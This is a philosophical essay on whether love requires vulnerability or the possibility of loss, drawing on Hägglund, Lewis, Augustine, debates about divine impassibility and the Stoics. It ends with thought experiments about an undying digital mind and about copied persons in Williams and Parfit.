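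C. S. Lewis, who wrote popular defences of Christianity as well as the Narnia books, kept the journal published as *A Grief Observed* in the weeks after his wife, the American writer Joy Davidman, died in July 1960. In a passage reprinted in *C. S. Lewis Daily* (2024), he says that he wants the old life back, with its jokes, drinks, arguments and lovemaking, and that this is exactly what he can never get. Michael Shindler quotes another passage in *Hägglund's Defense of Faust* (Church Life Journal), a Catholic reply to Hägglund. There, Lewis pictures himself and Joy as two eternal globes. Earthly life is a plane that cuts through both and leaves two circles, and he misses the point where the circles touched. Being told that her globe goes on doesn't help him. In Spectrum's *Life and Grief Observed*, Hägglund comments that love is a commitment to caring for someone over time, and that even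 if Lewis's hope for eternity came true, it would not give him back the life he shared with Joy.

In the fourth book of his *Confessions*, Augustine remembers a friend of his youth who died of a fever in their home town. Everything the two had enjoyed together became unbearable to him, and he moved to Carthage to get away from it. Writing as a bishop some twenty years later, he thinks his mistake was to love a man who was going to die as if he never would. He says the happy person loves his friends in God, whom nobody can lose.

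The third case is Abraham. In Genesis, God orders him to sacrifice his son Isaac, and an angel stops him at the last moment. Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* presents him as the model of faith because he gives Isaac up and at the same time trusts that he will get him back. Hägglund agrees that religious faith demands this, and thinks it is a good reason to reject such faith. In his view, a father who loved Isaac for his own sake, and knew how fragile he was, would refuse to kill him even if God commanded it. According to *Martin Hägglund's Case for Socialism* in The Nation, Hägglund reads both Augustine and Kierkegaard as in conflict with their own better insights.

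### From care to loss

Behind these readings is an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To care about someone is to be committed to keeping something going, such as her life or one's life with her.
2. Such a commitment makes sense only if the thing could fail or one could lose it.
3. What is eternally secure cannot fail, and nobody can lose it.
4. So nobody can care about what is eternally secure.

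Hägglund calls this kind of commitment secular faith. He uses "secular" in its old Latin sense of worldly and temporal, and "faith" because nobody has a guarantee of success. In The Irish Times' *How ditching religious faith can set you free*, he says that everyone practises secular faith by keeping up any commitment. So Lewis's grief shows that he has it too, whatever he believes about heaven.

Secular faith combines commitment, uncertainty and motivation. Suppose Nadia has been friends with Paul since school. Her commitment is more than fondness, because she rings him, remembers his operation and visits him afterwards. She is uncertain, because the friendship could lapse whatever she does. Knowing this motivates her to ring him tonight. Jensen Suther, one of three respondents to Hägglund in *Time and Timelessness* (Neuhouser, Ypi and Suther, 2021), gives the example of being a writer. Nobody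 can be certain of being one. A person acts on the belief that she is a writer, and whether she is right depends on what she goes on to write and whether other writers recognise her as one.

The account of commitment is convincing, since somebody who claimed to care about Paul but never did anything for him would owe an explanation. The role of uncertainty is more complicated. The parents of a child who will certainly die within a month are as devoted as any parents, and they can still affect how that month goes. Care seems to need something that could go better or worse, which isn't quite the same as something one might lose. The prospect of loss also isn't people's only motive, since a man building a sandcastle with his granddaughter usually isn't trying to prevent anything.

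Hägglund thinks the argument rules out heaven, however it is described. In an essay printed with the three responses, he discusses a 1975 article in *U.S. Catholic* called "Heaven: Will it be Boring?", which answered that heaven offers eternal activity and "eternal social concern". He replies that there would be nothing in heaven to be concerned about. Williams predicts boredom, whereas Hägglund says that an eternal activity cannot stop and needs nobody to maintain it, so it would not be anyone's activity at all, even a boring one.

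Hägglund's objection confuses two ways in which something might go on forever. It might go on because nothing could stop it, or because the people involved never do stop. A choir that sang forever would still have fallen silent if its members had stopped singing. Likewise, two people might stay friends forever because they keep up the friendship, even though either could let it go. The objection applies to an activity that continues without anyone's effort, but an endless friendship need not be like that.

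### Three different conclusions

Hägglund moves between several conclusions, sometimes within a few lines. In his essay he first says that concern presupposes that something "can go wrong or can be lost". In the next paragraph he says that what we love can matter to us only because we understand ourselves as mortal, and that we have to believe we will die. His book shifts in the same way. Restall (2024), in *Finitude, Eternity, Love, the Good & Martin Hägglund's This Life*, quotes it as defining secular faith both as devotion to a life that will end and as caring for anything vulnerable to loss. So the claim might be that we must be able to lose the beloved, that the beloved must be mortal, that we must believe the beloved is mortal, or, as in the essay, that we must believe we ourselves will die.

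The step from loss to mortality is the weakest because, as Fischer and Ferrero argued, immortals could lose one another too. Suppose Miriam knows that her friend Leo cannot die. He could still stop answering her letters, come to sneer at everything they both used to care about, or slowly forget her, like Greene's long-lived person. In each case she would have lost her friend without his dying. Her friendship with Leo therefore involves commitment, uncertainty and motivation, as Nadia's with Paul does, and none of the four steps of the argument refers to death.

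Losses like this are common among mortals too. A man whose wife has severe dementia may lose the jokes, the arguments and most of the other things Lewis lists, years before she dies.

Hägglund could say that only death makes a loss irrevocable. But if Leo forgets the summer he spent with Miriam, she becomes the only person who remembers it, and a second summer would not be the same one. Hägglund could also use "mortal" more broadly. The Sydney Review of Books traces *This Life* back to his earlier work, in which the possibility of loss applies to everything that lasts through time. Lewis says something similar when he calls time "one more name for death". Leo is mortal in that sense, because his future is open and might go badly. But then the argument counts only against a timeless existence and gives no reason to think that Leo's endless life lacks care.

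The conclusion about belief is hard to test, because Hägglund says that people's understanding of themselves as mortal can be implicit in what they do. Suppose a woman who sincerely expects to live forever in heaven sits up all night with a sick friend. Hägglund can say that she must implicitly take their time to be limited, or she would not have stayed. But a simpler explanation is that her friend was in pain and she wanted to help. Restall, like Kolodny, points to children, whose choices matter to them before they have any idea how long a life is.

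Suppose Miriam could not lose Leo in any way, because he could never leave, change or forget her. She could still care about him if he could be unhappy. She would want him to have a good year and might be able to help. A line from the book in Goodreads' *This Life Quotes* links a person's being irreplaceable to the sense that one could lose them, but Leo seems irreplaceable even here, because an equally amusing stranger could not take his place. Caring about Leo would leave Miriam nothing to do only if nothing could ever go wrong for him. Hägglund's phrase "can go wrong or can be lost" covers both possibilities, and the first seems to matter more.

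The same distinction helps with Abraham. If Abraham is right that God will give Isaac back, he won't lose his son. Hägglund objects that such confidence leaves no room for care. Kierkegaard insists that Abraham loves Isaac with his whole soul, and would be a murderer if he did not. But one can condemn Abraham without settling whether he is confident or loving, because Isaac would still feel the ropes and the knife and know that his father was holding it, even if God later raised him from the dead.

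### What the mourners wanted

Lewis's grief shows that he wanted a particular life with a particular woman, in time and with bodies, and that a changeless eternity would not have replaced it. It doesn't show that he wanted that life to be at risk. He would presumably have taken it back with a guarantee against cancer, and they could still have argued. His complaint is about a changeless heaven, and he allows that literal family reunions "on the further shore" would be different, but calls them unscriptural.

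In *Spiritual Values for Those Without Eternal Life*, Schilbrack (2019) calls these two kinds of heaven "timeless repose" and "everlasting fellowship". In the first, the soul rests in union with ultimate reality and does nothing else. In the second, people go on doing things and meeting one another. Schilbrack's grandfather, in his eighties, looked forward to seeing his wife of sixty years there. Hägglund holds that an endless life would be as meaningless as a timeless one, but he needs a different argument against each. His argument against everlasting fellowship is that immortals would have no reason to do anything sooner rather than later. This is close to Scheffler's argument from scarce time, and the case of Vera and her baby is a reply to both.

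Hägglund also says that people who hope for reunion are using God as a means of getting their loved ones back. Shindler largely agrees, and thinks that many popular ideas of heaven are really secular. But he denies that this exposes a contradiction in Christianity. After his daughter died, Martin Luther told his congregation that Christians ought not to mourn, although he was grieving himself. Luther and Augustine both knew that their feelings didn't match their faith, and they thought the feelings were at fault. Pointing out the mismatch doesn't settle whether the feelings or the faith was right. This is a good reply, though it leaves Shindler defending a rule against mourning that he admits seems alien. He also cites Pope Benedict XVI's view that union with Christ draws believers towards one another, so loving God need not compete with loving people.

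Grief may not conflict with belief in heaven. Restall mentions Jesus weeping at the tomb of his friend Lazarus. In John's Gospel, Jesus weeps after saying he will wake Lazarus, and minutes before doing so. Nineteenth-century parents who saw a son off to Australia, never expecting to see him again, could weep on the quay while believing he would do well there. Lewis can miss Joy in the same way without doubting that she still exists. Another difficulty for Hägglund's reading of Augustine is that Augustine was not yet a Christian when his friend died. His tears for his mother Monica, some ten years later, are better evidence, since by then he shared her hope of heaven and was ashamed of crying.

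Lewis's views also changed. The Christian Century describes him moving in the later pages to praise, the Eucharist and resurrection. If the early pages are evidence of what he cared about, the later ones are too, though they don't cancel what he wrote earlier.

Schilbrack's most serious objection is that Hägglund defines religion too narrowly, as the pursuit of eternity. People pray for good weather, an easy childbirth or a safe journey, and none of this devalues life on earth. Bookforum's *Martin Hägglund's Visions for a Valuable Life* similarly quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who sees no clear connection between the religious impulse and hope for an afterlife. Schilbrack adds that people who expect reincarnation are in a sense immortal, yet in every life they take risks, suffer and hope for things that may not happen. He concedes that Hägglund's criticism still applies to many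 believers, but how many has little bearing on whether love needs the possibility of loss. The example of reincarnation is more relevant, because people who are reincarnated would never finally cease to exist but could still lose each other at every death.

### Depending on what does not depend on you

Restall, a philosopher at St Andrews, thinks that dependence is the crucial concept in *This Life*, and that a better account of it makes secular faith compatible with religion. Hägglund defines being finite as depending on others and living in relation to death. He objects that God doesn't depend on us. If what a believer ultimately cares about is secure whatever she does, her actions make no difference to it.

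Restall replies with the example of a mathematician who devotes her life to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nothing she does will make the conjecture true or false, but she may not come to understand it better, her powers will decline, and she will probably die without a proof. Her work is as risky as any Hägglund describes, though the risk lies in her relation to what she loves rather than in the thing itself. A believer's love of God could be like that, since she might lose her faith without God losing anything. However, numbers are an odd thing to love, and they can't love anyone back. The example shows that people can be devoted to something invulnerable, but it doesn't show that they could be friends with it.

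Restall also distinguishes two ways of thinking that a finite life is incomplete. One treats its losses as illusions, and this really is incompatible with secular faith. The other holds that finite lives and their losses are real, but have their full meaning only as part of something infinite. He puts Martin Luther King, whom Hägglund discusses at length, in the second group. King was confident that God's justice would come in the end, but he still had every reason to march, because the end might be a long way off and justice between people exists only if people act justly.

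Restall admits that this leaves a harder question. If God will eventually put everything right, perhaps people are like toddlers in a playground, whose troubles matter only until a parent picks them up. Restall doesn't fully answer this question, but the comparison seems to support his view. A father who knows that his daughter's scraped knee will heal still cares about it, and runs to her because it hurts now.

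His other suggestion is less helpful. He points out that some things are already safe from loss because they are past. Once somebody has climbed a mountain, it will always be true that she climbed it, just as it will always be true that Lewis was married to Joy. But Lewis knew this, and it didn't help him, because he wanted to go on being married to her.

### Caring without clinging

Impermanence is a central Buddhist teaching, so Buddhists already accept that people can lose those they love. Many of them conclude that one should care for people without clinging to them. Hägglund answers that this combines two different aims. Someone who meditates to become calmer or more compassionate is using Buddhist techniques for a secular purpose, which he welcomes. The religious aim is release from all suffering, and he thinks this requires release from life itself, in a final nirvana where there is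 nothing to do and nobody to be. He adds that even someone who meditates to get rid of her anxiety about death does so because she is anxious not to waste her life being anxious.

That last point is unconvincing because wanting to spend one's time well isn't the same as being anxious about it. Buddhist writers and scholars also dispute Hägglund's account of nirvana. The blog Ratio Juris (2019) finds much that is mistaken or misleading in an earlier version, which described the goal as a state in which "everything ceases to matter". Schilbrack points out that the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna denied any difference between nirvana and the ordinary world of birth and death. Some Buddhists hold that nirvana extinguishes craving, not the person. Hägglund knows of this view but treats it as one more escape from time, and Schilbrack thinks he has mistaken a metaphor for a literal claim.

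Amod Lele, a Buddhist who writes the blog Love of All Wisdom, says in *Defending the removal of suffering* (2021) that he shares core elements of Hägglund's critique of Buddhism but still thinks removing suffering is a worthy goal. In *Grappling with impermanence* (2020), he argued that most Buddhists in history have not in practice treated worldly things as unworthy, and that they were not wrong in this.

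Care without clinging seems possible, up to a point. A woman sitting with a dying friend can want him to be comfortable and do everything she can for him without begging him to stay. She may well be a better friend to him than somebody who can't bear to hear the word "cancer". It is less clear that she could love him if his death would not hurt her at all. Hägglund thinks that somebody invulnerable to grief would have lost the capacity to care.

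### How quickly people recover

Dan Moller's work on bereavement suggests that people are less vulnerable to grief than Hägglund supposes. *Love and Death* (Moller 2007) reviews psychological studies of widows and widowers and finds that many, perhaps most, return to normal within a few months. In one study, nearly half showed not even mild depression. In another, the bereaved had significantly more symptoms than a comparison group only at two months after the death. About one in ten felt dramatically better than before. A large proportion of those still deeply unhappy several months later had been deeply unhappy while their spouses were alive. Among white people who remarried, the median wait was 1.7 years for men and 3.5 for women.

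Moller acknowledges that some people never recover, and that the risk of dying rises sharply after the death of a spouse. But he notes that men whose wives go into hospital with a hip injury face a comparable risk, especially after the first few months. Much of the danger therefore probably comes from practical dependence on a wife rather than from grief. Most of the studies rely on self-reports, which he thinks are more likely to exaggerate grief than to hide it, because people expect the bereaved to suffer and like them better when they do.

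Moller argues that people can love their husbands and wives even if losing them hardly hurts. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that caring about something means making oneself vulnerable to losing it, so a cynic might conclude that people who hardly suffer from a loss didn't care very much. Moller replies that people make sacrifices for their spouses and feel pain at their smallest misfortunes. He thinks they adapt after the loss because humans adapt to almost everything, including being refused tenure, which academics wrongly expect to ruin their lives.

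Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but feel no grief at all. When a husband drops dead, his wife shrugs and sees what is on television. Moller uses them to show that there is something to regret about recovering too easily, and most people would agree. They are also a counterexample to Hägglund. A woman who walks through fire for her husband is committed to him and acts because she could lose him, so she meets every condition of Hägglund's secular faith, yet she never grieves. Loving someone may therefore require that one could lose him, but not that the loss would hurt for long, or at all. One can doubt that a person so unmoved by her husband's death ever loved him, but then it is hard to explain why she would walk through fire for him.

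Hägglund could reply that psychological data don't affect his argument, because he sees anxiety about death as a condition of leading a free life, not a state of mind that people could get over. Suther likewise warns against reading secular faith as a matter of psychology. This reply protects the argument but weakens the evidence from mourners. Lewis's wife died on 13 July and he sent his journal to a publisher on 27 September, so the whole book comes from the first eleven weeks, when even people who recover well are often struggling. In an extract that *C. S. Lewis Daily* reprints, a voice in his head tells him that people get over these things. He is ashamed to listen to it, and then a "sudden jab of red-hot memory" silences it. If Moller is right, most people do get over such losses.

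Moller gives two reasons to regret that people recover quickly from bereavement. The first concerns how much people matter to each other. A player matters to a baseball team if the team would struggle without him. If a widower is soon as happy with someone else, his first wife may have mattered less than she thought, because he needed a companion and her unique qualities made little difference to how well he managed. The second reason is that emotions are partly how people perceive value, so somebody who feels little a year after losing a person he adored can no longer fully take in what he has lost.

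The first reason seems overstated. Remarriage shows that a widower can be happy again, but not that his second wife replaces the first. He might still give almost anything to have his first wife back, and that would not be unusual. Lewis reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the second reason. He wrote that "passionate grief does not link us with the dead" (quoted by Brothers Judd), and he found that he saw Joy more clearly as the worst of it passed. He also came to regard bereavement as a phase of marriage, "not the interruption of the dance, but the next figure" (quoted in Tillman 2025, *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, a dissertation that Moller supervised).

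If that is right, the studies may be measuring the wrong thing. They record depression and well-being, so a cheerful widow who talks to her husband's photograph every morning would count as recovered. Moller mentions that some people report grieving long after their happiness has returned to normal, which suggests that love can outlast distress, though in some cases it doesn't. Aaron Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks we should be dismayed simply because we may stop caring about the people we have lost, whether or not we then fail to see what they were worth. A wife who thinks about this while her husband is alive has good reason to mind, although in ten years she may not.

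At the other extreme, Moller's Sub-resilient people grieve as much after fifty years as they did after half an hour. Their losses always hurt as much as they should, and they never remarry. Such a life would be hard enough for someone who died at eighty, and far worse for anyone who lived much longer than her friends. If she lost one close friend every ten years, after a thousand years she would have a hundred griefs, each as bad as on the first day. She could hardly bring herself to make another friend. Augustine was able to, and he says the company of new friends helped him most in Carthage.

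## The God who cannot suffer

Augustine advised people to love their friends in God, whom nobody can lose. He also believed that nothing could hurt God. Until the nineteenth century, nearly all Christian theologians held that God is impassible, meaning that he cannot suffer and that nothing his creatures do affects him. In *Closeness with God*, Mullins (2022) writes that such a God feels only "pure undisturbed happiness". The same theologians held that God loves people better than anyone else does. If both beliefs can be true together, love does not require vulnerability.

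A God who cannot suffer is a more extreme case than any of the immortals discussed so far. Fischer's immortals could be lonely or betrayed, and even Moller's Super-resilient people, who never grieve, presumably mind physical pain.

Not every early Christian agreed that God cannot suffer. *Does the Father Suffer* quotes the third-century theologian Origen as writing that the Father "is not impassible" and suffers a passion of love. But Thomas Weinandy, a Capuchin priest who defends the traditional doctrine in First Things' *Does God Suffer?*, counts Origen among that doctrine's supporters. Weinandy says many if not most theologians now think that God suffers, and he attributes the change to the misery of industrial Britain and then to the Holocaust.

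### Whether caring has to hurt

Jürgen Moltmann, a German theologian, made the best-known case for the change in *The Crucified God* (1972). He retells Elie Wiesel's story of seeing the Nazis hang a boy, who took half an hour to die, in the camp at Buna. A man asked where God was, and Wiesel heard a voice inside him answer that God was hanging on the gallows. Weinandy points out that Wiesel was describing the loss of his belief in a just God, whereas Moltmann took the story to show God suffering with the victims. Moltmann's argument doesn't depend on the story, however. He argues that "the one who cannot suffer cannot love either", because a being whom nothing can affect cannot be involved in anybody's life.

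The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff reached a similar conclusion more carefully. Wolterstorff (2010), in *Suffering love*, begins with Augustine's grief for his friend. He had lost a son himself, and in a book about it, which Patheos' *Love and pain* quotes, he says that some people "do not suffer much, though, for they do not love much". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To love someone is to value how she fares, which is more than acting for her good out of duty.
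2. Anyone who values something is delighted when he believes it is going well and disturbed when he believes it is going badly.
3. God loves people and knows that many of them are faring badly.
4. So God is disturbed.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Wolterstorff distinguishes valuing from evaluating. A man sorting potatoes can evaluate them, putting the good ones in one pile, without caring about any of them. But Wolterstorff can't imagine someone who values a thing yet feels not even slight delight when it flourishes or slight distress when it is ruined.

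Chow (2018), in *The Passibility of God*, considers an objection to the claim that love requires emotion. A father with unusually muted emotions who looks after his children as well as any other father doesn't seem to love them less. If his emotions were then gradually reduced to zero, it is hard to say when he would stop loving them. Chow answers that love probably depends on how strong the father's feelings for his children are relative to his other feelings. With no emotions, he would feel no more at his child's death than at the cancellation of his favourite television programme.

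But he could still give the child far higher priority than the programme in his choices, just as the Super-resilient would make great sacrifices for spouses they won't mourn. Chow would probably say that this shows only what he judges to be important, as with the man and his potatoes, but people don't make comparable sacrifices for potatoes.

Even if Wolterstorff is right about valuing, his argument shows only that a lover must feel better when things go well for the beloved than when they go badly, not that the lover must suffer. Suppose that an ordinary mother's happiness ranges from −10 to +10 depending on how her son is doing, and another mother's ranges from 80 to 100. The second mother's happiness depends on her son just as much, but she never suffers. Valuing seems to require this variation, but it may not require happiness to fall below zero.

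### Undisturbed love

The most thorough modern defence of the traditional view is Richard Creel's *Divine Impassibility* (1986). According to *Hartshorne and Creel on Impassibility*, Creel asks separately whether the world can affect God's nature, will, knowledge and feeling. He thinks God's knowledge depends on the world, because God has to know what free creatures decide to do, but God's feeling does not. According to a review of *Divine Impassibility*, Creel holds that God knows the grief and pain of others while knowing himself to be eternally blissful.

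Creel's main argument, which Chow retells, is that a God who suffers raises worse problems than a God who cannot. If God suffers in proportion to his love, he suffers more than anyone ever has. The philosopher Charles Hartshorne accepted this and described God as enduring "infinitely more evil than we can imagine". Believers would then have to pity God and might want to pray for him. A spiteful person could also hurt God by doing what grieves him. If theologians instead say that God suffers only a little, their own reasoning implies that he loves people only a little.

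Creel's argument is a good one against treating suffering as a measure of love, as Hartshorne comes close to doing. A woman whose daughter falls ill suffers more than she did the week before, but she needn't love her daughter more. How much a lover suffers depends on how things are going as well as on how much he loves. The argument is less successful as a defence of undisturbed love. It shows that a suffering God would be awkward to worship, but such a God might still be the only kind who could love.

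Weinandy tries to explain how a love that nothing disturbs could be love. A rock feels nothing because it has no love, he says, whereas God's love is already complete, so nothing that happens could increase it. A human parent has to change from anger to forgiveness when a child says sorry. God doesn't have to change, and a sinner who repents feels the same love as before, but as forgiveness instead of rebuke. Weinandy also thinks that compassion means removing the cause of someone's suffering, not sharing the suffering. He argues that a God who suffered would want to relieve his own pain as well as other people's, so his help would be partly selfish.

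Weinandy quotes the theologian Michael Dodds, who argues that if a friend's suffering on my behalf consoles me, I must be taking some sort of joy in his suffering while he is sad about mine. But people in trouble usually take comfort in learning from their friend's sadness that they matter to him, and would still rather he weren't sad. If so, the sadness is valuable as evidence of love, and a God who cannot suffer might provide other evidence.

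Chow accepts both sides. She can't conceive of a full love that leaves the lover invulnerable, but she also thinks that suffering is an evil and vulnerability to it an imperfection. She compares this to hearing of a dish that tastes "like fried liver, but good". She can't imagine such a taste, but she can't rule it out. She concludes that believers should think of God as loving them vulnerably, while believing that he really does something similar that involves no suffering and that nobody can picture.

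That attitude may be reasonable for someone who already believes, on an authority she trusts, that God loves her, but it gives no one else a reason to believe that invulnerable love exists.

### Perishable or vulnerable

The theologians ask whether the lover must be vulnerable, while a short exchange in the journal *Philosophy* concerned the beloved. In *Thank God For Evil?* (1983), Freya Mora asked why God would permit earthquakes and famines. She answered that happiness requires love and that the object of love must be perishable, so a world without loss would have no happiness.

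Susan Lowe objected in *No Love for God?* (1985) that if we can love only what is perishable, nobody can love God, who does not perish. A religious reader may find that hard to accept, even for the sake of explaining earthquakes. *Evil and the Vulnerability of God* (1987) replied that nearly all the trouble came from one "admittedly unfortunate word", "perishable". It argued that if Mora had written "vulnerable" or something similar, her account of love would also have covered an eternal and all-powerful being.

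The change makes it possible to love God again, and it also allows for friendships like Miriam's with Leo, who could not die.

But the change gives up much of what Mora wanted to explain. If people can love whatever is vulnerable, God could have made them immortal, like the people Fischer describes, and they could still have loved one another. Mora could then explain why people can hurt one another's feelings, but not why an earthquake should kill them. *Evil and the Vulnerability of God* promises to restore "whatever strength it had" to her solution, but it seems to weaken that solution as an explanation of death.

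It also threatens the traditional doctrine, because a God who is vulnerable in Moltmann's sense can suffer. Chow describes a position that might avoid this, in which God wants people to love him in return but isn't pained when they don't. People could refuse him what he wants, so he would be vulnerable to failure but not to hurt. Whether that is enough for Mora's account of love depends on what the substituted word has to mean.

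### Love as exposure

Philosophers with no theological purpose have also made vulnerability part of love. In *A Tripartite Theory of Love*, Shpall (2018) defines love as devotion that makes the lover vulnerable and expresses liking. Devotion means keeping something near the centre of one's choices. Vulnerability means being especially disposed to strong emotions, such as joy, pride or heartbreak, in response to what happens to the thing one loves. Shpall means this to cover a blind man's love for his guide dog, a novelist's for his book and Saint Teresa's for God. So on his view only the lover has to be vulnerable, which is the opposite of Mora's requirement. Teresa could be heartbroken by losing her sense of God's presence, even if God cannot be hurt.

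Niko Kolodny thinks that to love someone is to value one's relationship with them. He defines emotional vulnerability, in a passage quoted in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (Wong, 2025), as partly a disposition to have favourable or unfavourable emotions depending on one's beliefs about how well or poorly the other person has fared or will fare.

J. David Velleman describes love as an arresting awareness of another person's value that disarms our usual defences against being hurt. This vulnerability comes before any particular feeling or desire. Someone whose defences are down may feel sympathy and delight, but he may also feel resentment, and he may or may not want to look after the other person or live with her.

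Shpall reverses the order and explains vulnerability by devotion. People fear for a garden in a storm because they care about the garden, and rejoice at a sister's engagement because they care about the sister. This is convincing, but it doesn't explain why vulnerability is part of love rather than an effect of it. Shpall says that love consists partly in these emotional dispositions, because failing to be moved by something's fortunes is "pretty conclusive evidence" that one doesn't love it. But evidence can be conclusive without being part of what it is evidence for. A child's fever may show beyond doubt that she has an infection, yet the fever is an effect of the infection.

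### Epictetus and the father who ran away

The strongest opposition comes from the Stoics, who held that only a person's own character can be good or bad for him. *The Victory of a Stoic God* compares Augustine's God to the Stoic sage, who is free of passions and kind to everybody. Later religious writers argued over whether people should try to eliminate emotion or only moderate it. According to *Christians on Moderation versus Eradication*, Philo, a Jewish philosopher in Alexandria, ranked Abraham with the moderates and Moses with those who had eliminated it. Abraham mourned his wife Sarah, but Philo thought his grief was only an involuntary first pang, not yet a real emotion.

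The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught around the year 100, tells people in his *Handbook* to remind themselves when they kiss their child that they are kissing a mortal, so that the child's death will not shatter them. In the *Discourses*, though, he says that he doesn't want to be unfeeling like a statue and that a person should keep up his relationships as a son, brother, father and citizen.

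In the same work, an official tells Epictetus that when his little daughter was dangerously ill, he was so upset that he left the house and stayed away until he heard she was better. He thinks this was natural in a loving father. Epictetus asks whether the girl's mother and nurse loved her too, and whether they should also have left. The father admits that if everyone had loved her as he did, she would have been alone. Epictetus concludes that the father didn't leave out of affection.

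The story gives Weinandy's suspicion about selfish compassion some support, since the father was relieving his own distress rather than his daughter's. Fear got in the way of his care, but the mother and nurse were presumably frightened too, and they stayed. Most parents of sick children manage to be useful while frightened, so the story is a better argument for self-control than for invulnerability.

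### A child who is always safe

Suppose Irena learns for certain that no illness, accident or violence will ever harm her six-year-old son, Mikel. She stops listening for his breathing at night and lets him climb trees. We have no reason to think she loves him less. He still comes home in tears when nobody picks him for a team, and she still puts down what she is doing to comfort him. Almost any parent would badly want Irena's certainty, and would be astonished to hear that it would make them love their child less.

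The guarantee could go further and ensure that nothing bad ever happens to Mikel. Irena would then never again be sad on his account. By Kolodny's definition she would still be emotionally vulnerable to him, because she would be sad if she believed that he was unhappy, just as a glass in a locked cabinet is still fragile. She would also have plenty to be happy about, such as his learning to swim and telling her jokes. Hägglund would object that care requires something that could go wrong, and Irena may have less to do. But she would have lost occasions for fear and sorrow, not her love for Mikel. So danger to the beloved isn't part of love, and fear is at most a sign of love in parents whose children are not safe.

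To test whether the disposition itself is part of love, we have to change Irena and leave Mikel as vulnerable as other children, because she keeps the disposition even when he is made safe. Suppose she now knows exactly how he feels and is as steadily happy as Creel's God. When he breaks his leg, she is perfectly content as she drives him to hospital, cancels her holiday and sleeps in a chair by his bed for a week.

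She is devoted to him, and it would be unfair to call her a bad mother. But if Mikel found out years later that his death would not have troubled her at all, he would probably feel that something had been missing. He already has proof that she would have done anything for him, and it doesn't seem to be enough, so he must lack something other than evidence of her devotion. He wanted to be one of her aims, but also to matter to how her life went.

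However, Irena might have given him what he is missing without feeling pain. If she had dropped from radiant to merely content when he broke his leg, like the mother whose happiness runs from 80 to 100, he would have made a difference to her. This suggests that love in the fullest sense includes being moved by how someone fares, and that fear and suffering are the forms this takes in beings whose happiness is as modest and easily upset as ours. The weak point in this view is that a mother who was merely content at her son's funeral would still seem to have misunderstood what had happened. If that objection is decisive, it supports Moltmann and Wolterstorff. Creel's God falls short on either view, because creatures make no difference to his happiness.

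### An undying mind that can be moved

Suppose that a digital mind feels joy when its friend Clara is well and distress when she isn't, and that it will never die. It would meet Moltmann's and Wolterstorff's requirement for a lover, which is that others can affect him, not that he can die. It would also meet Kolodny's definition of emotional vulnerability, though to love Clara in his sense it would have to value a relationship with her too. On Mora's original view, which requires the beloved to be perishable, the mind could love Clara, but she could not love it. Replacing "perishable" with "vulnerable" removes that obstacle.

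For Shpall, it would matter whether the distress came from devotion. If designers had made the mind feel distress at bad news about Clara, but it never gave up any time for her, it would have the reactions without the devotion that is supposed to explain them. A mind that was distressed because it was devoted to Clara would pass Shpall's test.

Velleman's account raises a less obvious difficulty, which has nothing to do with how long a mind lives. Humans are guarded with most people, so letting down their guard with one person is significant. A mind whose designers had made it completely open to everybody would have no defences to lower for Clara in particular. It might be warm to her and she might hurt it, but the same would be true of anyone else who wrote to it. Its designers might have to give it some reserve before it could love anyone in Velleman's sense.

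For Epictetus, the mind would be in the same position as the father who ran away, because its peace would depend on something it doesn't control. He would advise it to look after Clara and accept whatever happens. Irena's case suggests that designers who built in that attitude from the start would leave out part of love. They also couldn't use Chow's defence that such a mind loved people in a higher way that nobody can conceive, because they have no revelation about it to rely on.

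They would have a practical reason to be tempted. A digital mind might have far more friends than any human, which would make the suffering that Creel thought absurd in God a real possibility. If it had a million human friends and one in a hundred died each year, it would lose about twenty-seven every day. Grieving for each one as a human grieves for a close friend would leave it in permanent agony and no use to its surviving friends. Its designers could limit how much each death hurt, as Creel's moderate opponents do in their accounts of God, or they could limit the number of its friends.

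## Mary Smith and her copies

A digital mind with a million human friends might manage better if it were copied. Its designers could start a hundred copies from one record and give each copy ten thousand friends, so that each lost about two friends a week instead of twenty-seven a day. Clara might then wonder whether the copy that answers her is still her friend, and whether it matters which copy answers.

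Williams raised nearly the same question about humans in "Are Persons Bodies?", an essay in *Problems of the Self*. He imagines a device that takes all the information out of someone's brain and stores it while surgeons repair the brain. He thinks that when the information is put back, the patient really remembers her past, unlike a man who learns about his childhood from an old diary. The surgeons could also put the information into a new brain in a new body. But then they could make several people this way, all with the memories and character of one woman, Mary Smith.

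If people could be copied, there would be two ways of counting them. A room with two Smiths and three Robinsons would contain five people in one sense and two in another. Philosophers call the five "tokens" and the two "types". Similarly, the word "banana" has six letters or three, depending on whether you count repeats.

Suppose a man loves one of the Mary Smiths. He might love her in spite of her being a Mary Smith, as people already love someone in spite of a strong family likeness. Williams expects that as the copies had different experiences and grew less alike, the man would feel surer of what in particular he loved. Or he might love her simply as a Mary Smith, in which case he really loves the type. He would visit a run-down Mary Smith nearby rather than see none, just as an opera lover might prefer a poor provincial *Figaro* to no *Figaro*. Williams thinks that much of what people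 call love would "begin to crack" in such a world. He concludes that people should not undervalue their dependence on bodies, and that equating love of a person with love of a body, though grotesquely misleading, may not be a deep mistake.

### Parfit's reply

In *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) agrees that loving a type would be disturbing, partly because a type such as the English Rose can't love anyone back, any more than the number nine can. But Parfit denies that a lover has to choose between loving a body and loving a type.

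Parfit borrows an imaginary community from Thomas Nagel. Once a year, everybody over thirty steps into a machine that destroys their brain and body and makes a replica that is exactly similar except that it hasn't aged. The machine never makes more than one replica of a person at a time. Suppose that a newcomer falls in love with Mary Smith, and she then uses the machine. Parfit thinks the newcomer ought to love her replica, because the replica has Mary's character and remembers everything they have done together. The newcomer would have no such reason to love Mary's identical twin, who has no memories of their time together.

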